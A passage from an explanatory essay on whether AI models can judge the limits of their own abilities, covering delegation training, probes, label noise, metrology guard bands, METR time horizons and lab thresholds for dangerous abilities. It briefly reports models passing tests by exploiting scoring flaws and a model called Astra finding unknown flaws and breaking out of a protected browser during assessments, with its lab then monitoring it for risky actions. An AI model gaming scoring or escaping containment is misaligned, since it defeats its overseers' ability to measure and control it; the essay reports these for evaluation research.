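Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce example outputs, which were either a verdict alone or a rationale followed by a verdict. The rationales came from the model itself or from a larger "teacher" model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own rationale and verdict 16 times for each problem. Each verdict earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 otherwise, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

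A problem provides no signal for reinforcement learning when all 16 verdicts agree, because every output then earns the same reward. The untrained Qwen models chose "self-solve" for nearly every problem, so Yang and colleagues first trained them only on problems that had received both verdicts. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose "self-solve" for 484 of the 490 test problems.

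They scored the verdicts by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. A verdict's F1 score is high only if the model is usually right when it gives that verdict and usually gives it when it should, so a model cannot do well by always giving the more common verdict. On mathematics, the untrained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, would have scored 0.43 by always choosing "self-solve". The table shows how training changed this model's self-assessment and how much of its original accuracy it kept.

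| Training | Mathematics, macro-F1 | Mathematics, accuracy kept | Science, macro-F1 | Science, accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Supervised, verdict only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Supervised, own rationales | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Supervised, teacher's rationales | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

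Reinforcement learning gave the best verdicts on mathematics for all six models. Its lead was smaller on science, and for the largest Qwen model both kinds of training with rationales gave better verdicts there.

Much of the improvement on mathematics required only coarse judgment. The 490 test problems consisted of 300 school word problems, 100 harder competition-style problems and 90 from the AIME, a difficult American competition. Yang and colleagues shuffled the trained model's verdicts among problems from the same source, which removed any information about individual problems but kept the share delegated from each source. The shuffled verdicts scored 0.70, so about two-thirds of the rise from 0.51 to 0.80 could come from recognising the type of problem. The rest shows that the model can also distinguish problems within a source. All six trained models beat their own shuffled verdicts,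 by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

Trying the task first can still work better than a trained forecast. Yang and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-4B answer each question five times and measured how much the answers agreed. Their agreement scored 0.78 on mathematics, slightly below the trained model, but 0.75 on science, well above the trained model's 0.64. The trained forecast takes much less computation, though, using about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per mathematics problem instead of five full solutions.

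### When training moves the boundary

Supervised training on the verdict alone damaged the ability that the models were supposed to judge. Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its accuracy on mathematics, and OLMo2-7B kept only 2%. The two largest Qwen models kept more than 80% on mathematics, but on science one kept 49% and the other 7%. The models may have learned to reply with a single word, which leaves no room to work out an answer.

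Yang and colleagues noticed the problem because they retested every model after training. As they trained Qwen3-4B on science verdicts, its verdicts agreed more with the labels from before training but less with new labels. Suppose an agent can do tasks 1 to 70, and training teaches it to say "I can" for all of them but leaves it able to do only the first 10. Its verdicts would match its former ability perfectly but be wrong about sixty tasks.

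In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described what they used to do.

One way to avoid this is to leave the model that solves the problems unchanged and train a separate component to judge it. Yang and colleagues tried a classifier that reads the model's internal representation of the question, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Both left the models' accuracy almost intact, but their judgments scored only 0.62 to 0.73 on mathematics, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same runs.

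Reinforcement learning had little effect on average accuracy, but accuracy could still have risen on some tasks and fallen on others. To check, Yang and colleagues compared the labels of individual tasks before and after training. They first had to work out how many labels would change by chance.

### How precisely labels can locate a boundary

Two sets of five attempts by the same model at the same task can yield different labels. The table shows how often this happens under the rule that one success in five is enough.

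| Success probability | Chance of the label "self-solve" | Chance that two labels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.13 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.30 | 83% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 97% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 0.1% |

When the success probability is between about 0.01 and 0.44, the two labels disagree more than 10% of the time, so five attempts are not enough to tell reliably which side of the boundary a task is on.

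Yang and colleagues used 32 attempts at each task to estimate the average disagreement, which was 5.4% of tasks across eight combinations of model, training and test. The average is low because most tasks are far from the boundary. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of labels differed from those before training, no more than chance would produce. The boundary therefore does not seem to have moved, although the comparison could have missed a change affecting 2 or 3% of tasks.

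Label noise also limits how well any self-model can score. Even a self-model that knew every success probability exactly and always gave the more likely label would conflict with the actual label whenever the five attempts happened to go the other way. The rate of such conflicts is between half the average disagreement between two labels and the full amount. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the average disagreement was 4.3%, so even a perfect self-model would conflict with the label on 2 to 4% of tasks. The trained model did so on 12%, so label noise can explain at most about a third of its errors.

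More attempts would move the boundary between these labels as well as make them more precise. If one success is enough, increasing the number of attempts to ten lowers the boundary from a success probability of 0.13 to 0.07. To reduce the noise without moving the boundary, an experimenter has to fix a threshold for the success probability and use the extra attempts to estimate that probability.

### Where the remaining errors fall

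Qwen3-4B's mathematics scores after reinforcement learning imply that it could not solve 113 of the 490 problems. It delegated 63 of these and attempted the other 50. It delegated only 10 of the 377 problems it could solve. Five in six of its errors were therefore overestimates of its ability. This suggests that its self-model still places the limit of its ability too high, but a blurred self-model could make the same errors if most problems near the limit lay just beyond it.

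The *untrained* Qwen models judged each problem 16 times, and some problems received both verdicts, attempt and delegate. Of these, 62 to 70% were ones the model should have delegated, compared with 20 to 34% of all problems. Yang and colleagues regard them as the boundary cases, where the model should delegate but sometimes chooses to try. One would expect this pattern if the models overestimated their limit and gave inconsistent verdicts near that estimate, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how close these problems were to the boundary.

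The models also hesitated on only a minority of the problems they misjudged. For each of the three larger Qwen models, at most 183 of the 2,260 training problems received both verdicts. The model should have delegated at least a fifth of the training problems, or about 450, so on most of those all 16 of its verdicts agreed. Since these models nearly always chose "self-solve", most of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models are more consistent about what they can and cannot do, but on the problems they should have delegated, these models were mostly consistent in overestimating themselves.

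The trained models responded to difficulty even on tasks unlike those in their training. On Omni-MATH, a separate set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B's rate of "self-solve" fell from 91% in the easiest group to 6% in the hardest. Yang and colleagues also used Python programming problems to test models trained only on mathematics or only on science. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results on 60 problems at each of three difficulty levels.

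| Difficulty | Mathematics-trained: "self-solve" | Mathematics-trained: solved in one attempt | Science-trained: "self-solve" | Science-trained: solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 76% | 97% | 76% |
| Medium | 80% | 32% | 64% | 33% |
| Hard | 33% | 18% | 28% | 13% |

Before training, the model chose "self-solve" for at least 98% of problems at every difficulty level. After training, the gap between the share of problems it chose to self-solve and the share it solved was widest at medium difficulty, as expected if errors cluster near the limit of its ability. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B trained on mathematics, however, the gap was widest for easy problems.

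These gaps also don't measure how often a model misjudges a problem. The mathematics-trained model learned from labels that required only one success in five attempts, so it should choose "self-solve" for more problems than it solves in a single attempt. A model can also match its success rate exactly while picking the wrong problems. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the teacher's rationales, it chose "self-solve" for 82.4% of problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79% of its choices were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had always chosen "self-solve".

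### Predictions from a model's activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers that each layer of its network computes while it processes a text. A *probe* is a simple predictor trained on these numbers. If a probe can use the activations for a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly, the model contains information about whether it will succeed, even if it never expresses it.

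Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions for six models. They averaged each model's activations separately for questions it answered correctly and questions it answered wrongly, then scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. On other trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. The probes also worked on several kinds of question they had not been trained on, reaching 0.73 to 0.88 for which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 for simple arithmetic. On school math word problems, which take several steps of reasoning, they reached only 0.50 to 0.60, close to guessing.

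A probe can thus work well on the questions it learned from and be almost useless on others. Even on trivia, it is unclear how much the activations contributed, because for five of the six models a predictor that used only the wording of the question did better than the probe. The probe did better on most of the other sets, which is stronger evidence that activations contain information that the wording does not.

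Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict in advance. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B was right on 87% of mathematics problems and the probe had an AUROC of 0.78. At high effort, accuracy rose to 92% but the AUROC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still there but harder to extract. Success may also depend more on how the reasoning goes, which a probe cannot read from activations recorded before the reasoning starts. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether probes trained on mathematics work on programming.

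Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report much better separation in *Stop Before You Fail*. For four models that reason at length, a simple classifier used the model's activations for a question to predict whether the model would solve it, with 97 to 99% accuracy. They mixed problems from four competitions of different difficulty, so the classifier may have benefited from recognising the easier ones, as Yang and colleagues' models could. Zhang and colleagues caution that the signal may partly reflect the question's difficulty.

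Zhang and colleagues also found that, among the questions a model solved, those near the classifier's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those farther away. Randerath and Frey's participants similarly answered slowly near the limit of their reach. Questions near the line were those for which the classifier's estimated probabilities of success and failure were about equal. Zhang and colleagues did not define closeness by how often the model solves a question in repeated attempts, so the result does not show that token use peaks at the capability boundary.

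Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A long solution may therefore be a sign that a problem is hard for people, not that it is near the model's own limit.

### The model itself or difficulty in general

A self-model could make good predictions just by knowing what is hard for language models in general. Kim and Moon found that other models' accuracy predicted a model's performance better than its own forecasts did, which shows how useful such knowledge can be. But this knowledge would not predict failures peculiar to one model, and a safety margin based on general difficulty might not prevent them.

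Yang and colleagues used 722 programming problems to test whether their trained models' verdicts reflected more than general difficulty. They compared each model's verdicts with its own success rate over 32 attempts and with that of OLMoE, a model from a different developer. A *partial correlation* measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the influence of a third. The partial correlation between the verdicts and the model's own success rate, controlling for OLMoE's, was 0.22 to 0.32. The partial correlation between the verdicts and OLMoE's success rate, controlling for the model's own, was 0.04 to 0.09. They conclude that the verdicts track the model's own competence.

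This conclusion is too strong, because OLMoE is a single model with its own quirks. Suppose a model's success rate depends only on general difficulty, while OLMoE's depends on general difficulty plus its quirks, and the two rates correlate at 0.6. Suppose also that the model's verdicts are a noisy estimate of general difficulty and correlate at 0.4 with its own success rate. The verdicts' partial correlation would then be 0.33 with the model's own rate, controlling for OLMoE's, and 0 with OLMoE's rate, controlling for the model's own. This is close to what Yang and colleagues found, even though these verdicts contain no information specific to the model. Replacing OLMoE with the average of many models would make the test much more convincing.

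Blandfort and Pawar used such an average for a wider range of behaviours, in twelve versions of models from six developers. On their capability test, the models did poorly on largely the same subjects. Only about 4% of the variation that could be measured reliably was specific to a single model. The table shows how well different predictions tracked a model's accuracy across subjects.

| Prediction | Correlation with the model's accuracy |
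|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
| The model's forecast about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' actual accuracy | 0.83 |

Asking the model about itself instead of AI agents in general made almost no difference. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this is weaker evidence about capability than about other behaviours, because the models differed so little in capability that each had little specific to itself to know. Their models also had no training in self-assessment, and they predicted accuracy for whole subjects, where averaging over many questions hides much of what is peculiar to a model. There may be more for a model to know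 about itself on single tasks, since the success rates of the Qwen models and OLMoE in Yang and colleagues' programming test had correlations of only 0.53 to 0.67.

Training can improve a model's predictions about itself without giving it privileged access to itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models from three families on questions about their own behaviour, including how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The models improved overall, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question they had not trained on. But when the researchers tested the trained models' predictions across different models, the results did not consistently point to privileged access, so general knowledge of how language models behave could explain the gains.

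Some of their questions bear directly on the margin for error because they ask whether a small change to a prompt would change the answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a school mathematics problem with 623. Both predicted that the answer would stay the same if a short misleading statement were inserted. When Zeng and colleagues inserted it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. If a model can't predict when a small change would make it fail, its self-assessment is a poor guide to whether its success is safe or lucky.

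### Plotting errors against the success rate

Errors cluster at a boundary in a related kind of judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four language models whether a fixed procedure could check each condition in a set of rules or whether someone would have to judge it. For example, a program can check whether a firm kept its records for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was "adequate". The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On regulations, where many conditions are borderline, kappa was only 0.20 to 0.50.

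Rhodes also reworded the conditions without changing their meaning. Claude Opus changed 33% of its verdicts on borderline conditions and 5% on clear ones, while GPT-4o changed 44% on borderline conditions and 7% on clear ones. This comes close to directly testing epistemic safety, since a verdict that depends on the wording could easily have been different.

The study is only an analogy, because these verdicts concern rules, not the models' own abilities, and because other language models supplied most of the answers that Rhodes treated as correct for real rules. It also gives a reason not to rely on agreement between models. On the rules for one working AI agent, 17% of the conditions that all four models called checkable were not checkable.

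For judgments of ability, a direct test would plot how often a self-model is wrong against how often the agent succeeds. An experimenter could carry it out in four steps:

1. Fix a competence threshold, such as a success probability of 0.5, and state it when asking the model for its verdicts.
2. Have the model attempt each task many times, and divide the attempts at random into two halves.
3. Use one half to estimate the task's success probability and the other to decide which verdict is right. If the same attempts served both purposes, a lucky run would make a task look easier and "I can" look correct at the same time.
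4. Plot the share of wrong verdicts against the estimated success probability, and subtract the share that label noise would produce even for a perfect self-model.

The subtraction matters most near the threshold. If the true success probability is 0.6, a majority rule over five attempts wrongly labels the agent unable 32% of the time. With 32 attempts, this error rate falls to about 9%, or below 1% if the success probability is 0.7. Testing with few attempts can therefore make even a perfect self-model appear to make errors around the threshold.

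If a narrow peak remained at the threshold after the subtraction, a safety margin could prevent those errors. If the error rate stayed high for tasks at which the agent almost never succeeds, a margin would not be enough. Repeating the plot with a predictor based on other models' results would show whether the self-model captures anything beyond general task difficulty.

Yang and colleagues have already collected most of the data for such a plot, with 32 attempts at each of 722 programming problems and the trained models' verdicts on all of them. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to such a plot, with its comparison by level of difficulty. How often the labels disagree implies that at least 80 or so of the 722 problems have uncertain labels under the rule of one success in five. That is enough for a rough picture of the errors near that boundary, but probably too few to measure the width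 of the band precisely.

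## Safety margins for claims about what a system can do

Laboratories that certify products must decide from imperfect measurements whether a product meets a requirement, much as an agent must when it judges its ability near its limit. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for how far inside a limit a measured value must lie. Applying these rules to abilities is a reconstruction. It treats the competence threshold as the limit and an observed success rate or a self-model's estimate as the measurement.

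### Guard bands

The simplest rule is to accept a product whenever its measured value is within the limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, warns that such a verdict can have a 50% chance of being wrong when the measured value is very close to the limit. A *guard band* is the distance a laboratory keeps between the limit and the values it accepts. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, describes it as "a safety factor built into the measurement decision process".

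Laboratories often make the guard band twice as wide as the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a product accepted under this rule has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. ILAC lists several rules for customers to choose from. Their risk ranges from up to 50% with no guard band to less than one in a million with a band of six standard uncertainties. No width removes the risk entirely, so someone who agrees with Williamson that knowledge allows no error in any close case cannot use the list to find the right width.

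Police need a guard band on the other side of the limit, because they want to be sure that a driver has broken it. In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar device has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. By the same arithmetic, a driver measured at 104 km/h was speeding with a probability of about 97%, but gets no ticket.

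With a guard band on each side of the limit, a laboratory can reach three verdicts: the product conforms, it does not conform, or the measurement is in the borderline band and the evidence supports neither claim. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* calls the third verdict an "inconclusive result" and gives no rules for acting on it. ILAC allows laboratories to divide it into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail", depending on which side of the limit the measurement fell. An agent could similarly say "probably yes" or "probably no" about tasks in the band.

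OIML's guide also gives an example of how to find the width of the guard band. Farmers may not use nandrolone, a steroid that occurs naturally in some animals, to promote growth. A laboratory wants to flag a sample only if the probability that it exceeds the limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre is at least 95%. It prepares ten samples with a concentration close to the limit, measures them and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. The guard band is 0.37, so the laboratory flags samples from 2.37 upwards. If it had known the standard deviation exactly, a band of 0.33 would have been enough. The extra 0.04 is needed because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

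The laboratory measured its errors close to the limit, and anyone who tests a self-model should do the same, because a low average error can hide large errors near the boundary. OIML's guide also assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic error it knows of. An overconfident self-model's estimates therefore have to be lowered before the band is set, because a band that allows only for random scatter will not correct for an agent that always places its boundary one digit too high.

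Guard bands matter most when many products lie close to the limit. OIML points out that a process that rarely produces such items has few chances to result in wrong verdicts. But AI models tend to become more capable from one version to the next, so their developers are likely to have a model close to any given threshold at some point.

### How many attempts a claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's success probability is at least 0.9, an evaluator needs a test that an agent below 0.9 would pass less than 5% of the time. The table gives the number of independent attempts such a test requires.

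| Claimed success probability | Attempts needed if all succeed | Attempts needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Claiming 99% thus takes about ten times as many attempts as claiming 90%. The evaluator also has to decide the number of attempts and permitted failures in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the agent succeeds 29 times in a row will eventually pass almost any agent. An agent with a success probability of 0.8 reaches such a streak after about 3,200 attempts on average. ILAC likewise expects laboratories and customers to agree on the decision rule before any measurement.

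If an agent succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, the result falls just short of supporting a claim that its success probability is at least 90%, using a 5% threshold. An agent with a success probability of exactly 90% would do at least this well 5.8% of the time. The exact lower bound is 89.8%, the success probability that gives a 5% chance of 95 or more successes. With 96 successes, the bound is 91.1%, which supports the claim. The guard band for a 90% claim based on 100 attempts is therefore six percentage points.

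The next table shows all three verdicts for a threshold of 0.9, with 95% confidence required for each claim.

| Attempts | Successes for "at least 90%" | Successes for neither claim | Successes for "below 90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Impossible | 16 to 20 | 15 or fewer |
| 100 | 96 or more | 85 to 95 | 84 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 916 or more | 884 to 915 | 883 or fewer |

With 20 attempts, even a perfect score falls in the middle zone. Ten times as many attempts would still leave the zone about a third as wide.

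The guard band reduces false claims but also rejects more true ones. If the evaluator accepted any score of at least 90 out of 100, an agent with a success probability of 0.89 would pass about 45% of the time. Requiring 96 reduces this to about 1%. But an agent with a success probability of 0.95, which is above the 0.90 threshold, then passes only 44% of the time. It would need about 200 attempts to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim.

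An evaluator can test a self-model in the same way, by having the agent attempt only tasks it has said it can do. If the agent succeeds at all 29 tasks chosen at random from these, the evaluator can claim that it is right at least 90% of the time when it says "I can". This is often the more useful claim, since users mainly rely on the agent in those cases. It is still an average, so easy tasks can dominate it.

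The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same few tasks are not. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who ran the agent six times on each of five tasks it always completes would record 30 successes in a row, but these would be little evidence of how it would do on other tasks of the same length.

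### What the attempts leave out

These calculations account only for chance in which tasks were sampled. They assume that future tasks will come from the same source as the tested ones, which is often untrue. METR's tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually check the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

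OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. In October 2026 they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the software that serves models to users. Anyone who judged the agents by monitoring alone would have greatly overestimated their success at this coding, however many attempts they had tested.

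In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap may arise because METR times contractors who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would still leave the METR-based estimates three or four times too long.

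The software around a model also affects what it can do. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports results from ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. Meta's Muse Wonder Full model completed 56% of the tasks in one software environment and 38.1% in another. Over three identical runs, even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded every time in fewer than half of cases. A claim about a model's ability should therefore name the software environment as well as the time and the tools.

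Another problem is weak *elicitation*, where evaluators fail to bring out what a model can do, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or too little computation. This makes "it cannot" claims unreliable, because a model that failed might have succeeded with better elicitation. It doesn't undermine "it can" claims, since a success shows that the model can succeed under the conditions of the test. METR first tries each new model on a small set of tasks to choose suitable software, and later checks whether the model had enough computation. An "it can" claim may still be wrong if the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR's reviewers look for such cases and rescore them.

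### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's tests also show how gradual a real capability boundary can be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, not by how long the model works. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which corresponds to a competence threshold of 0.8.

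A model's 50% and 80% time horizons, the lengths of task it is expected to complete 50% and 80% of the time, can be far apart. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the length of the longest task the model counted as able to do by a factor of about eleven.

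Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to a model's results, using the logarithm of the human time. On such a curve, if p is the success probability at tasks of length T, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(T₅₀/T).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and b is how much it rises each time the task length halves. For p = 0.8, the left side is ln 4, or 1.386. The 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a difference of 3.42 halvings. So b is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405, and halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5.

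The table uses this slope to extend the curve. Only the 50% and 80% rows are METR's estimates. The others are extrapolations beyond the data, and METR does not endorse them.

| Success rate | Task length for a person |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 hours |
| 10% | 206 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 95% | 1 minute 53 seconds |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

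If the curve held at all task lengths, the model would almost always succeed at tasks of a few seconds, and its success rate would not fall to nearly zero until tasks took about six working years. Between these extremes, a user could not tell from length alone whether to expect success. OpenAI's research tasks suggest a similarly gentle slope. Success rose from 35% on tasks of four to eight hours to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. This is only one comparison, on different tasks and models.

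The slope also determines how wide a safety margin in task difficulty a guard band requires. With 100 attempts, an agent has to score 96% to support a claim of 90%, a guard band of six points. On this curve, the agent's success probability reaches 96% on tasks about five times shorter than those at which it is 90%. For the multiplying model with the sharp boundary, one digit fewer is enough.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust the lower rows of the table. He reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A margin measured in minutes works poorly wherever shorter tasks are not easier. If Fithian's finding is right, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a 3-minute task instead of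 a 27-minute one may hardly improve its chances, and its real 90% horizon could be under two minutes.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Even a perfect score on 228 independent tasks would support a claim of only 98.7%. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If more than one task in a hundred were broken, even an agent that never made a mistake would score below 99%.

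In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph with a 50% success criterion does not address reliability at all. That is true of the 50% horizon alone, and the 27-minute figure shows how much it can leave out. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. But horizons can grow at similar rates and still be very far apart.

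### How uncertain the horizon is

The slope describes how gradually success declines, but evaluators are also unsure where the curve lies. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ended.

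METR had already enlarged its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But in its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described the larger set as "now nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

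A test that is too easy to measure a model's 50% horizon may still be hard enough to measure its 80% horizon, as Marcus also points out. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, well below the 16 hours at which METR's warning begins. The test may therefore still be useful for claims about what the model can do reliably, though it is much less useful for claims about what the model cannot do.

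In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve quickly on some tasks but were weaker at those requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, a weakness that a long time horizon for coding would not have revealed.

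### "It can" and "it cannot"

A claim about what Claude Opus 4.6 can do half the time should use the lower end of its interval, five hours, and a claim about what it cannot do half the time should use the upper end, 66 hours. The evidence supports neither claim for a 12-hour task, even though 12 hours is METR's best estimate of the task length the model can complete half the time.

"We have not shown that the model can do this task" is a much weaker claim than "we have shown that it cannot". A cautious evaluator can consistently decline to say either that the model can do the task or that it cannot. Evaluators test whether a model can do a task by looking for successes under ordinary conditions, but to show that it cannot, they have to give it the best available tools and instructions and still see it fail.

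It takes as many consecutive failures to show that a system rarely succeeds as it takes consecutive successes to show that it rarely fails. After 29 failures in a row, one can claim with 95% confidence that the success probability is below 10%, and after 299, that it is below 1%. For a dangerous ability, even 1% may be too high, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, 299 of them at 1% each give a 95% chance of at least one success. So anyone claiming that a model "cannot" break into a system should state how many attempts an attacker might make, and how easily the attacker could tell which one had worked.

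Whether to treat a model as having an ability depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as does whether an agent should abstain. The same evidence can therefore justify both guarding against an ability and refusing to rely on it. If the ability is breaking into power stations, and wrongly treating the model as unable would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly treating it as able, one should treat it as able whenever the probability that it has the ability is above about 5%. If the harms are reversed, as when the model is to manage a hospital's records, that probability has to be above about 95%.

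If a company's evidence falls in the middle zone, it can reasonably tell regulators that its model might be able to find serious security flaws and also tell customers not to count on it to find theirs, even though the two statements can look contradictory.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's public handling of its model GPT-6 Astra passed through this middle zone. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including "High" and "Critical" levels for cybersecurity. A model is at the Critical level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

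On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Although it did not yet claim that the model had, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

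OpenAI made the stronger claim on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

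These successes are strong evidence that Astra can carry out such attacks, but they do not show how often it succeeds. Even a perfect score on 20 tasks would only support a success rate of at least 86%, and OpenAI does not claim a perfect score on the newer flaws. The definition is also imprecise, because it does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how many attempts the model may have. OpenAI's confidence that Astra had crossed the threshold therefore depended partly on expert judgment about where the threshold was.

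OpenAI had previously taken precautions ahead of a threshold. *Path to Astra* describes a February 2026 model as the first that the company "treated as High" in cybersecurity, which doesn't imply proof that the model was at that level. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company described how it would strengthen its safeguards. In effect, it keeps a guard band on the "cannot" side. But its posts about Astra give neither the width of this band nor a confidence level, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the same rule each time.

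*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes one of Anthropic's thresholds as the point at which the company's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

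After 11 weeks of checking inside Anthropic, METR's best estimate was that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Both ranges include 2, so a rule with guard bands would not have supported a claim that the acceleration was above or below that threshold.

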